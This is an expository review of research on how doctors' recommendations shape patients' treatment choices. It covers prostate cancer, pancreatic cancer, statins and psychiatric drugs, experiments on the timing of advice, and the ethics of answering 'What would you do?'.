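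In *Determinants of Active Surveillance Uptake in a Diverse Population-Based Cohort of Men*, Xu, Bock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,688 men in Georgia and around Detroit and found a similar pattern. Men were 6.6 times as likely to choose surveillance if their urologist recommended it, and less likely to choose it if a wish for a cure or a longer life had strongly influenced them. However, these men were explaining a decision they had already made, and people tend to find reasons that fit what they chose.

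The review *Interventions that Facilitate Shared Decision-Making in Cancers with Active Surveillance* describes a 2004 study by Feldman-Stewart in which 76% of the men chose the treatment they had preferred when they finished a decision aid. This is a better sign that patients can keep their preferences through the consultation, although many of the men may also have been following a doctor who recommended the same treatment.

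*Multiple physician recommendations for prostate cancer treatment* (Underwood, Orom and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 158 patients who had chosen a treatment but not yet begun it. Many had consulted several doctors. Among those who saw only a urologist and received one recommendation, 5.7% chose something else. Among those who saw a urologist, a radiation oncologist and a primary care physician, 20% chose a treatment that none of the three had recommended. The groups are very small, and the percentages probably represent two of 35 men and three of 15. Men who seek out three doctors may also already be more inclined to disagree with a recommendation.

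The agreement rate is harder to interpret when doctors disagree, because a man can reject one doctor's advice and still count as following a recommendation. About 30% of the men who received recommendations from both a urologist and a radiation oncologist were given conflicting ones. Men who consulted a radiation oncologist had about a fifth of the odds of choosing surgery, though some urologists may have referred men they already thought better suited to radiation. A similar pattern appears with vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumor on the balance nerve. *Identification and synthesis of decision-making factors in vestibular schwannoma treatment* (Segers, Borsetto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nearly all patients who saw only a radiation specialist had radiation, while those who saw an ear specialist more often chose monitoring.

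Underwood and colleagues also asked the men why they had not considered particular treatments. The most common reason was that their doctor hadn't recommended them (45%), ahead of worry about side effects (31%). For these men, the doctor's recommendation determined which treatments they considered, not just how they chose among them.

*Relationships as Medicine* (Orom, Underwood and colleagues, 2016) also found that, among 1,166 men, those who reported a better relationship with their physician were more likely to choose the recommended treatment, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. But among men with low-risk cancer, this was especially true when the physician recommended more aggressive treatment, which is where following advice is most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

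### Pancreatic cancer in the Netherlands

Patients had more success in Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch centers. People with this disease usually have a short time to live. They can have FOLFIRINOX (an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs), a milder combination, or supportive care alone, which eases symptoms without attacking the cancer. More chemotherapy may help them live longer, but it also means side effects and days in the hospital.

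At the first consultation, the oncologist marked the patient's options on a one-page handout, and the researchers recorded which treatment the oncologist advised. Most patients then had a "timeout", typically of four days, when they could study an online decision aid at home and state a preference before returning for a second consultation to settle the treatment. Unlike the American veterans, these patients knew their diagnosis when they stated a preference. They had also already met the oncologist, so any disagreements the researchers found had either persisted through the first consultation or arisen after it.

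Fifty-nine patients stated a preference for one of the three options, and 22 of them (37%) differed from their oncologist.

| | FOLFIRINOX | Milder chemotherapy | Supportive care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who preferred it | 27 | 22 | 10 |
| Of these, oncologist preferred something else | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Received it when the patient preferred it | 91% | 57% | 44% |
| Received it when the clinician preferred it | 65% | 75% | 100% |

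Patients who wanted the strongest treatment nearly always had an oncologist who agreed, and nearly always received it. Only one of the ten patients who wanted no chemotherapy had an oncologist who agreed, and 44% received supportive care instead. That figure probably represents four patients out of nine, so it is less troubling than it would be in a large study, and one more patient would have made it a majority. At least three of those four must have received supportive care against their oncologist's initial advice.

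Clinicians didn't always get the treatment they preferred either. In the larger group of 97 patients in the table's bottom row, about a third of those whose clinician preferred FOLFIRINOX received something else. Some may have persuaded the clinician to change the plan, and others may have become too ill for it during the timeout, but Graus and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases. The 100% for supportive care is less surprising, because a patient can't have chemotherapy that no doctor will give.

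The number of disagreements is uncertain too. Some oncologists may have reported what they would advise if the patient wanted active treatment, which would exaggerate the conflict with patients who didn't. Clinicians also rarely offered the decision aid to patients for whom supportive care was clearly the right choice, which excluded many likely cases of agreement. Still, the clinicians seem to have underestimated how often patients prefer a different treatment. Before the study, only 3% of those surveyed expected patients to opt more often for a treatment the clinician didn't prefer.

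*Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions* reports a survey about depression in which people who wanted medication were more likely to get their preference than people who did not want it. Of 184 people who wanted medication, 162 (88%) were taking it. Of 113 who did not want it, 51 (45%) were taking it anyway. The survey doesn't show what the doctors had recommended, and some of those 51 may have accepted a drug they disliked because they thought they needed it.

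### When doctors advise against treatment, and when patients decline it

Some women with cancer in one breast want surgeons to remove the healthy breast as well. For women without a high genetic risk, this does not improve survival. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a 2017 study by Jagsi and colleagues of 1,569 women with no known genetic risk. Surgeons had advised 39% of them against the operation, and only 2% of those women had it. Of the women whose surgeon made no recommendation, 19% had it. In the wider sample, only 38% of the women who had considered the operation knew that it would not help them live longer.

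The ASCO Post reports another study in which 6.1% of women had the operation when their first surgeon advised against it, compared with 57.5% when the surgeon did not. These rates are so much higher than in the Jagsi study that the researchers must have counted a different group of women, perhaps those already interested in the operation. Women whose surgeon advised against it were more often dissatisfied with the decision (12.8%, compared with 7.6% of all the women), which suggests that some had gone along without being persuaded. Surgeons can also refuse to perform an operation they consider pointless, so the low rates reflect refusals as well as the influence of advice.

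Patients have more control over pills, because a prescription does nothing until they take it. *Assessment of Sex Disparities in Nonacceptance of Statin Therapy* (Brown, Chang and colleagues, 2023) covers 24,212 patients in Massachusetts whose clinicians had recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. All of them had heart or artery disease, diabetes or very high cholesterol, so the medical case for a statin was strong. Even so, 21.9% declined at first (24.1% of women and 19.7% of men).

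Most of those who declined a statin later accepted one, raising the acceptance rate from 78% at the first recommendation to 94% over an average follow-up of nearly eight years. Both figures are approximate, because the researchers used software to find refusals in clinicians' notes and would miss any that nobody wrote down. They also counted a prescription as acceptance, although some patients never take the pills.

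*Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance*, a study of older women with breast cancer, used a stricter standard. It counted a patient as departing from the recommendation even if she started the recommended treatment but had a lower dose or stopped early. The study did not systematically collect the reasons, so its data don't distinguish a woman who gave up chemotherapy because of its toxicity from one who never wanted it.

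The reasons patients decline are better known for statins. Xie, Martin and Turchin (2025), in *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk*, read the charts of 505 patients who had declined and found a reason in 293. Of those 293 patients, 51.5% wanted to try diet or exercise instead, 19.1% disliked taking medicines in general, 17.1% felt they were already taking too many and 10.9% feared side effects. Patients often decline insulin too, but more because they fear dependence or pain, or see needing it as a personal failure.

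These patients told their clinicians what they preferred, and for a time at least they went without the drug. Clinicians might reasonably think many of them were mistaken, because those who chose diet and exercise took about five years to control their cholesterol, no faster than those who declined for other reasons.

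## Experiments that vary the doctor's recommendation

Differences between the veterans' cancers account for part of the 77-point gap in treatment between those advised to have surgery or radiation and those advised to choose surveillance. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the recommendation at random, but few doctors would agree to recommend surgery that way, so nearly all of these experiments use imaginary choices.

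Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers a web questionnaire describing medical situations in which one treatment was obviously better for the person's health. The doctor recommended that treatment in some scenarios, recommended against it in others, and gave no advice in the rest. The recommendations significantly influenced what people chose. Bad advice drew some of them away from the treatment they chose when they had no advice, even though they had all the facts they needed to reject it.

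Still, following the bad advice may have been reasonable. If a real doctor advised against a treatment that looked clearly better on paper, most people would suspect that the doctor had noticed something they hadn't. The volunteers didn't know that in the experiment there was nothing more to notice.

### A torn knee ligament

In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) studied a preference-sensitive decision instead. They asked 201 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Tübingen, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. For most people with this injury, surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. The participants read about both treatments and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a video in which a doctor explained the treatments,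 told them the choice should depend only on their own preference, and recommended one. The researchers had picked the recommended treatment at random.

Before the video, the two groups had similar preferences. Afterwards, preferences averaged 3.51 in the group whose doctor recommended surgery and 5.64 in the group whose doctor recommended physiotherapy. 30% of participants named the doctor's recommendation as the most important reason for their choice. The doctor's gender made no difference.

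The recommendation also changed what people thought of the treatments. People advised to have surgery rated surgery 4.35 out of 7 on average, while those advised to have physiotherapy rated it 3.39, although the two groups had rated it about equally beforehand. The doctor in the video therefore seems to have persuaded people, at least to some extent. Someone who goes along with a doctor while privately disagreeing has no reason to think better of the treatment, and people filling in an online survey don't have to worry about a doctor's reaction.

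The effect is probably a little exaggerated, because the researchers left out anyone who couldn't remember which treatment the doctor had recommended, and forgotten advice is unlikely to have influenced people much. Participants became more certain of their choice and more satisfied with it when the advice matched what they already thought. But they may not need a recommendation to feel this way. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Meinhardt and colleagues cite, people became more satisfied after the consultation whether or not the doctor had recommended anything.

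### Advice against a stated preference

Students with healthy knees may not behave like patients. In a German experiment published in 2012, Rosmarie Mendel and her colleagues studied 102 inpatients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis. They described two drugs and asked each patient which one they preferred. They then presented an invented recommendation from a doctor for the other drug and asked the patient to make a final choice.

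About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the drug the doctor recommended. The rest, about 63% of all the patients, kept their own preference even though they had only a short description of each drug to go on.

The patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't. They may have given up something they wanted, or they may have been unsure from the start, which could have made them both easier to sway and less happy with whatever they chose. Since every patient received contrary advice, the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds if the researchers had asked them twice without advising them.

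### Early and late advice

Models of shared decision-making that include a recommendation usually put it after the patient has formed a preference. In *Does it matter whether physicians’ recommendations are given early or late*, Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016) tested whether this order protects the patient's preference.

The researchers recruited 208 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were about to leave psychiatric hospitals in Germany. Each patient read about two fictitious antipsychotic drugs, A and B, which were equally safe and effective but had different side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. The researchers wanted to recommend a drug that most patients would not have chosen, so they aimed to design drug A so that only 20% would prefer it, and tested the descriptions on 15 patients.

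The main experiment had three groups of patients. One group chose a drug without any advice. The early-advice group received the descriptions with a written statement that their physician recommended drug A, then chose. The late-advice group read the descriptions and chose a drug, then received the same statement and chose again.

| | No advice | Early advice | Late advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69 | 70 | 69 |
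| Chose drug A before any advice | 29 (42%) | not asked | 22 (32%) |
| Chose drug A in the end | 29 (42%) | 36 (51%) | 49 (71%) |

Of the 47 patients in the late group who first chose drug B, 27 (57%) switched to A. Nobody switched from A to B. Late advice swayed more people than early advice, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.024).

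The effect of early advice is less certain, because the nine-point difference between the early group and the no-advice group could easily be chance. But the late group made their first choice on the same information as the no-advice group, so those choices can reasonably be combined. Of these 138 patients, 51 (37%) chose drug A without advice. Compared with that figure, early advice raised the share by about 14 points and late advice by 34. No patient was advised to take drug B, so the gap between recommending A and recommending B might have been even wider.

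This result fits poorly with the rule that doctors should wait before making a recommendation. The rule rests partly on the concern that an early recommendation might act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from. Here, the patients who had already formed a preference gave way most. Hamann and colleagues warn that a late recommendation against the patient's preference could undo a process of shared decision-making in seconds.

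But waiting to recommend also lets the doctor fit the recommendation to what the patient wants, and the experiment doesn't test that benefit. The invented doctor recommended the other drug without considering the patient's preference or giving a reason, though the last step of a shared decision is supposed to include both. So the experiment doesn't give doctors a reason to recommend before listening, but it does suggest that stating a preference does little to protect a patient from a doctor who hasn't listened.

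Hamann and colleagues can only guess why late advice had more influence. Patients may give the most weight to whatever they heard last, or the advice may have carried more authority because it came after they had stated a preference. If a patient says she wants B and her doctor then recommends A, she may reasonably infer that he has considered B and found something wrong with it. A less interesting possibility is that anyone who answers the same question twice, with a hint in between, will suspect that the first answer was wrong.

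The patients' own ratings seem to reflect a mixture of persuasion and pressure. Those who switched tended to rate the advice as more limiting to their freedom than the rest of the late-advice group did (3.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.07), but they also rated it as more helpful (5.7 against 4.6).

The experiment has several weaknesses:

- Drug A turned out not to be very unpopular. With 42% of the no-advice group choosing it, many patients probably had no strong preference for either drug, which would make them easier to move.
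- The researchers assigned patients by shuffling the questionnaires and taking the next one from the pile. This is close to random, but not as secure as a proper random draw.
- A researcher sat with each patient and helped with the questionnaire, and could have influenced the answers without meaning to.
- About 23% of the patients had not entered the hospital voluntarily, and all of them were waiting for their doctors to discharge them. They may have been unusually reluctant to contradict a doctor, even on paper.

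This last point may also help explain why patients with schizophrenia switched more often than patients with multiple sclerosis in the 2012 experiment.

### Advice outside medicine

Psychologists have measured much more precisely how people use advice on questions that have nothing to do with medicine. In the standard experiment, a participant makes a numerical estimate, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise the first one. The usual measure of the adviser's influence is the weight of advice:

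weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 400 miles apart, hears an adviser say 600, and settles on 480. She has moved 80 of the 200 miles toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight she gives the advice is 80/200, or 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

If neither she nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, her most accurate estimate gives the advice a weight of S²/(S² + A²), where S is the typical size of her own errors and A is the typical size of the adviser's. If they are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, which is a simple average. If the adviser's errors are half as large as hers, the weight is 0.8.

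In practice people move less than that. A meta-analysis of 53 articles, with 17,296 participants, found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found little use of advice appear to have gone unpublished. Participants gave more weight to advisers presented as highly competent, but still only 0.48 on average. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's.

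Responses vary a lot around the average, though. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 such studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people more often ignored the advice. Relatively few adopted it outright.

### Do patients give advice more weight?

People cling to their guesses about distances but let a doctor talk them out of a drug they wanted. This may be because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. A person can move a guess 39% of the way toward someone's advice, but a patient who prefers drug B either switches to drug A or doesn't.

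To compare them, we can use a scale from 0 (certain to want B) to 100 (certain to want A), on which a patient picks A if she ends up above 50. If a recommendation for A counts as advice to move to 100, and patients give it the average laboratory weight of 0.39, a patient who starts at 40 moves to about 63 and switches to A. A patient who starts at 10 moves to about 45 and stays with B. Everyone who starts above about 18 ends up choosing A. So a weight that psychologists consider too low is enough to reverse all but fairly strong preferences, and a high rate of switching need not mean that patients are especially deferential.

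The knee experiment allows a rough check because its participants marked their preferences on a scale. If a recommendation for surgery counts as advice to move to 1 and a recommendation for physiotherapy as advice to move to 7, the advice to the two groups differed by 6 points. Their final preferences differed by 2.13 points, which implies an average weight of about 0.36, very close to the laboratory average. But the participants were students who had heard a doctor tell them to follow their own preferences, and real patients may well give advice more weight.

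There are good reasons why they might. Doctors know far more about treatments than patients do, so the formula above justifies giving their advice a high weight on medical facts. People also follow advice more when they are uncertain. When participants in the meta-analysis knew nothing about the adviser's competence, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on questions of opinion or prediction. This is a little worrying for preference-sensitive decisions, where the patient is supposed to know best. Finally, most laboratory advice comes from a stranger through a computer, and participants can ignore it without offending anyone, but patients find it harder to contradict the doctor who will treat them.

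Advice can also backfire. In four studies of consumer choices, *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004) found that when experts or software gave unrequested advice that contradicted people's first impressions, some deliberately chose the opposite. Hamann's late-advice patients were in a similar position and felt slightly more restricted than the early-advice group, but none of them moved away from the recommended drug. Perhaps people are less quick to suspect a doctor's motives than a salesman's.

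### Imagined and real choices

Nobody in these medical experiments had to live with the treatment they picked. This could exaggerate the influence of advice, since participants lose nothing by agreeing to a fictitious drug and may please the researcher, while a real patient who dreads being tired all day has a reason to argue. It could also understate that influence, because a written recommendation has less force than a trusted doctor speaking to a frightened patient. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

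A few studies combine experiments with evidence from real consultations. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) examined what happens when surgeons admit that surgeons tend to favor surgery. Patients who heard this admission were more likely to choose surgery, both in a randomized experiment and in recordings from Veterans Affairs hospitals. The recordings alone would have been hard to interpret, because surgeons who made the admission also recommended surgery more strongly.

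Researchers can randomize real recommendations more easily when they vary only how doctors deliver them. The Pharmacy Times article *Conversation a Powerful Motivator to Get More People Vaccinated* reports a 2016 trial by Brewer and colleagues on the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Doctors at some clinics learned to announce the vaccination briefly, assuming parents were ready to accept it, while doctors at others learned to open a conversation about it. Vaccination rose by about 5% more in the clinics trained to make announcements than in untrained clinics, and the conversation training made no difference. The effect is modest, but the trial changed only the wording of a recommendation doctors already made.

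Participants in the drug and knee experiments also had to give a final answer almost immediately after the advice. A man with early prostate cancer usually has weeks to decide, and in that time he can talk to his family, see another specialist or find that he still doesn't want the operation. None of these experiments measured how many of the people who switched would have switched back given more time.

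## How doctors arrive at a recommendation, and what they answer to "What would you do?"

In nearly all of those experiments, the researchers decided what the doctor would recommend. A real recommendation starts from test results and published evidence. For the veterans with prostate cancer, it depended mainly on the cancer's grade. But doctors who agree on the medical facts may still recommend different treatments.

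One obvious reason is specialty. University of Utah Health cites a survey that asked specialists what they would choose if they had early prostate cancer. Among the male surgeons, 79% would choose surgery, and 92% of the radiation oncologists would choose radiation. These doctors seem to believe in what they offer. Presumably people who believe in surgery are more likely to become surgeons, and years of operating do little to weaken that belief.

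Guidelines should narrow such differences, and they also affect how doctors present their advice. In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* (2025), about half of the clinicians explicitly advised chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery, often at the start of the consultation. Many of them said "we" rather than "I", speaking for the team, and some cited "the guidelines". These references to the team and the guidelines may be accurate, but a patient who hopes to avoid surgery then has to disagree with a whole profession instead of one doctor.

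Lown and Victor (2018), in *Should a Physician Offer Recommendations Based on Experience*, discuss a doctor who refuses to prescribe statins for high cholesterol although the guidelines favor them. They conclude that a doctor can sometimes justify departing from the guideline but should explain why. Otherwise the patient can't tell the doctor's own judgment from the profession's.

*Doctor, What Would You Do?* (Tucker Edmonds, Torke and colleagues, 2015) cites research on newborns with a severe heart defect in which doctors based their recommendations on the treatments their own hospitals offered. Peter Ubel, a physician at Duke University who studies medical decisions, says in Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011) that financial conflicts of interest can skew advice and that many doctors value things their patients don't.

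A doctor who doesn't ask what a patient values has to guess. Doctors may also guess whether a patient will take the pills or come back if things get worse, and worry about who will be blamed for a bad outcome. Researchers can get some idea of how much these guesses and worries affect recommendations by comparing what doctors recommend with what they would choose for themselves. A doctor choosing for herself has the same medical knowledge but doesn't have to guess about a patient or answer to anyone.

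### What psychiatrists recommend and what they would take

Rosmarie Mendel and her colleagues, who also ran the 2012 experiment with contrary drug advice, made this comparison in a randomized study published in 2010. At the annual congress of the German psychiatric association they approached 578 psychiatrists, and 515 took part. Each received a questionnaire describing one of two cases:

- A patient has felt increasingly sad and tired for three weeks. The choice is between an antidepressant now and watchful waiting, which means seeing whether the symptoms pass.
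- A patient with schizophrenia is having a relapse and sometimes forgets to take the tablets. The choice is between tablets and a long-acting injection.

The evidence did not clearly favor one option in either case. The researchers shuffled the questionnaires to randomly assign each psychiatrist one of three roles. Some advised the patient as they normally would. Others advised a patient who had asked, "What would you do if you were me, doctor?" The rest imagined having the illness and chose their own treatment.

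| | Ordinary recommendation | Recommendation after "What would you do?" | Choice for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant rather than waiting | 79.3% | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Injection rather than tablets | 46.4% | 58.8% | 14.1% |

No psychiatrist played more than one role, so the study doesn't show directly how many would advise one thing and do another. But the three groups presumably held similar opinions to begin with. If they did, at least 40 of every 100 psychiatrists would recommend an antidepressant that they would not take in the patient's place, and at least 32 of every 100 would do the same with the injection.

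Asking psychiatrists "What would you do?" did not reveal their personal preferences. In the depression case, those who were asked made almost the same recommendations as those who were not. In the schizophrenia case, their advice was even further from what psychiatrists chose for themselves, although that 12-point shift could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The wording of the questionnaire weakens this conclusion a little. After reading the patient's question, the psychiatrists had to say which treatment they would recommend, so some may have given their advice for the patient rather than what they would choose for themselves. They couldn't give both answers, as a psychiatrist could in a real conversation by saying "I'd probably wait, but I think you should start the drug". The psychiatrists were also only imagining that they had depression or schizophrenia, and might choose differently if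 they really did.

Doubts about whether the drugs work don't seem to explain the gap. Psychiatrists choosing for themselves thought the antidepressant and the injection were about as effective as the other groups did, and more effective than the alternatives most of them picked. But they expected the injection to be more unpleasant (4.3 on a six-point scale, against 3.6 among those giving ordinary advice). In the depression case, they also cared less about following guidelines than the psychiatrists who had heard the patient's question (3.3 against 4.2). They gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

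Mendel and her colleagues suggest several explanations. A psychiatrist who puts off her own treatment can trust herself to start it if she gets worse, but she may not trust a patient to come back. And if a patient attempts suicide while waiting, the psychiatrist who recommended waiting may have to answer for it. These two reasons are very different for the patient, because the first is a guess about the patient that may be right, while the second mainly protects the doctor. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

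Other doctors show similar gaps. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) describes an Israeli survey in which over two thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia and trouble eating, although a high proportion believed that the tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores. One explanation in the paper is that social norms, the workplace and the patient's family influence what doctors choose for patients, and that doctors don't feel these pressures when choosing for themselves.

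In *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, a British interview study, one family doctor would prescribe preventive drugs to patients with a risk score of only 3%, but said he would not take any himself. Several others dodged or refused to answer the question.

### Whether distance makes the advice better

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) surveyed American primary care physicians about two imaginary illnesses, randomly assigning each physician either to choose as the patient or to advise one. Ubel thinks the advice is sometimes better than the doctor's own choice, so the difference need not mean that doctors keep the better treatment for themselves.

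The 242 physicians given the first illness, colon cancer, had a choice of two operations. Either operation cures 80 of every 100 patients without complications. After the simpler one, the other 20 die within two years. After the other operation, 16 die and four survive with complications such as chronic diarrhea. When deciding for themselves, 37.8% of the physicians chose the simpler operation despite its higher death rate, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

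Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006), in *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?*, explain why choosing the simpler operation is odd. In their version of the problem, the complicated operation has four possible complications, each with a 1% chance: a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for waste), chronic diarrhea, a wound infection and an intermittent blockage of the bowel. The two operations differ only in what happens to four patients out of 100, who die after the simpler operation but live with a complication after the complicated one. The complicated operation is better for anyone who would rather have the complication than die.

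The second illness, which 698 physicians considered, was bird flu (Moyer, 2011, *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients*). Without treatment, 10% of infected people die and 30% go to the hospital. A drug lowers both figures, but it kills 1% of the people who take it and leaves 4% permanently paralyzed. Of the physicians choosing for themselves, 62.9% declined the drug, while 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended against it.

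Ubel argues that people recoil from vivid side effects when they imagine suffering them, while an adviser, who won't suffer them, can weigh the risks more calmly. His research had found that people consider life with a colostomy or paralysis better than death, and by that standard the physicians' advice was better than their own choices. He compared this with a study in which many people said they wouldn't approach an attractive stranger in a bar but would advise a friend to, presumably because the friend would face the rejection (BenefitsPRO, 2011). *A matter of perspective* (Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues, 2006) similarly found that some roles encourage "big picture" thinking about difficult risks, and suggests that doctors and patients try considering a decision from another person's position.

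Ubel is skeptical of some patients' stated preferences too. In a 2011 interview with Marketplace, he said patients who say they would rather be dead than in a wheelchair are almost always wrong.

This argument is convincing for the colon cancer case, because the researchers designed it so that nearly everyone should prefer the same operation. Still, a quarter of the physicians recommended the worse one, so distance only partly corrected the mistake. The flu case is less clear, since someone can reasonably dread paralysis enough to accept a somewhat higher risk of death.

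The argument hardly applies to the German psychiatrists. Neither of their options was clearly better, and a psychiatrist who dislikes the idea of injections isn't making an obvious mistake. Patients may dislike them just as much, and an adviser who doesn't fear needles may overlook that drawback.

Doctors sometimes recommend less treatment than they would accept themselves. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would take an intensive drug with a 1% chance of benefit, but 3% would recommend it to a patient. Among healthy people asked the same questions, 10% would take it and 21% would recommend it.

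So the gap alone doesn't show which choice is better. Timothy Quill, who wrote an editorial about the American study, told Moyer that doctors who notice such a gap should check themselves for bias. They could also tell the patient about it. If a psychiatrist said that she would hate the injection but that it prevents more relapses, the patient could decide whether the dislike was a fear to overcome or a good reason to take tablets.

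### What patients mean by the question

In a 2001 paper, Baylis and Downie, an ethicist and a legal scholar, distinguished "What should I do?" from "What would you do?" and argued that neither asks for an objective fact. The second question is also ambiguous. The man with prostate cancer may want to know what the urologist would do in his position, given the urologist's own marriage, job and fears, or he may want the urologist to apply medical knowledge to the patient's values. A urologist who would accept incontinence to be rid of a cancer could truthfully answer "surgery" in the first sense and, if the patient would not accept it, "surveillance" in the second.

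Some people mean something else by the question. The Incidental Economist's *What would you do if it were your kid?* quotes a physician who thinks people ask because they assume doctors choose the best option for those they love. They may also want the doctor to treat them as more than another case. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues add that patients may be asking for reassurance, permission, or help with how to think about the decision.

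Scherr (2017), in *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers*, went back to the recordings of 257 veterans to see who asks for advice and how. Patients or their companions requested a recommendation in 47 visits (18%), mostly in the second half of the conversation. They used some form of "What would you do?" in 17 of the 46 visits with a complete exchange (37%).

The men who asked for a recommendation knew as much about prostate cancer as the men who didn't, but were more anxious about it. They typically wanted to share the decision with the doctor, whereas the others leaned toward making it themselves. This suggests that patients who ask for advice usually aren't ignorant or trying to hand over the decision. But a few did hand it over. One man told his urologist that he would base his decision on what the urologist told him.

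Twelve patients or companions asked more than once, always after a first request had produced no recommendation. Five of the twelve then switched to asking what the doctor would do. Another man, who expected a refusal from the start, said, "I know you can't give me an absolute answer here", and asked what the doctor would do in his chair. Some patients seem to use the personal question to get around a doctor's reluctance to advise them. If the German results are a guide, this may get them a recommendation, but probably the same one the doctor would have given anyway.

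Doctors are often reluctant to recommend an option even when they have a clear opinion. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues cite a study in which specialists in newborn care declined to give parents a recommendation even though they felt more than 75% certain what should be done. In *What would you recommend doctor?* (2019), an analysis of clinical conversations, only one clinician gave a recommendation when asked. That surgeon began by saying "I can just give you information", then haltingly suggested removing only part of the breast, and later told the patient to decide for herself.

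### Whether the doctor should answer

The pediatrician and ethicist Robert Truog argued in 1999 that doctors should be reluctant to answer when parents ask, "If this were your child, what would you do?" As Smith (2006) explains his argument in *The Desperate Parent and the Lure of Experimental Treatment*, whether to withdraw life support from a child depends on values, and doctors are experts in medical facts, not in values. A good therapist would rarely tell a patient whether to get divorced, and Truog argued that doctors should likewise guide parents to a choice that is authentically their own.

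The comparison with therapy is weak because a therapist may have months to help someone decide, while parents in intensive care may have a day. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues warn that patients who receive no guidance may feel abandoned, or overwhelmed by sole responsibility for the decision. They also note that doctors can withhold a recommendation out of self-interest, because they fear liability if it turns out badly.

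Several ethicists replied to Truog. Lainie Ross argued in 2003 that the question deserves an answer. Alexander Kon wrote in 2006 that recommendations are often appropriate and, as Scherr summarizes his view, may be exactly what patients need. Jodi Halpern thought people who ask often want something else, such as emotional support. She wanted doctors to find out what that is and to give recommendations fairly sparingly.

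Truog's later position is close to Halpern's. Writing for KevinMD in 2013, he called "What would you do?" perhaps the most gratifying question he is ever asked, because it shows that parents trust him. He still tells young doctors not to answer it "simply and literally", but to use it to ask the parents what they hope for, what they fear most and which outcomes would be intolerable. CAPC, an American palliative care organization, points clinicians to similar guidance.

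This is good advice as long as the doctor eventually answers. The physician quoted in The Incidental Economist had sometimes asked people what they meant by the question and got puzzled looks, because they just wanted to know what the doctor would do. Scherr's patients who asked again after getting no recommendation probably wanted the same thing.

Baylis and Downie allow doctors to answer "What would you do?" but want them to disclose the values behind the answer. According to Tucker Edmonds and colleagues, the two consider an evasion or an unexplained refusal inadequate. A doctor may decline to answer if she can't find out what the patient values or doesn't want to reveal her own values, but she has to give that reason.

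Tucker Edmonds and colleagues apply this to a woman whose waters have broken at 23 weeks of pregnancy and who must decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate the baby. In one of their sample answers, the doctor says that she herself has a demanding job, a four-year-old and little family nearby, so she would worry about raising a child with serious disabilities and might choose comfort care. A patient with a large family nearby can see that the doctor's lack of family help doesn't apply to her, which she couldn't do if the doctor had said only "comfort care".

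British rules are compatible with this approach. According to *Is it morally permissible for general practitioners to disclose their opinion*, the General Medical Council lets doctors express personal beliefs only if the patient asks about them directly or indicates they would welcome such a discussion.

If the patient wants advice based on her own values, the doctor has to know them. *Choosing how to decide* (2026) answers the objection that doctors have no direct access to those values by arguing that doctors can ask, and that some patients are unclear about their own values and may need help working them out. However, this defense covers only clinicians who already know the patient well, so it doesn't apply to a urologist meeting a man for the first time.

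Another argument for giving advice is that it can spare patients some regret. *Crossing the Line* (Gastevski, 2002) summarizes the reasoning in Ubel's *What should I do, doc?* (2002), which described psychological benefits of recommendations. People mind harm caused by their actions more than harm caused by their failure to act. In the 1970s, the polio vaccine occasionally caused polio, but the risk was a tenth of the risk of catching it naturally. Some parents still refused the vaccine because they did not want to be responsible for making their child ill. If a doctor recommends the vaccine, the parents share that responsibility with the doctor and may find it easier to make the safer choice.

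Truog also speaks of taking some of the burden off parents' shoulders, and Tucker Edmonds and colleagues report that some parents don't want responsibility for a life-and-death decision even when they agree with it. This relief seems a real benefit, but bad advice can provide it as well as good advice. Doctors also want to avoid regret, which may be one reason the German psychiatrists recommended more treatment than they wanted for themselves.

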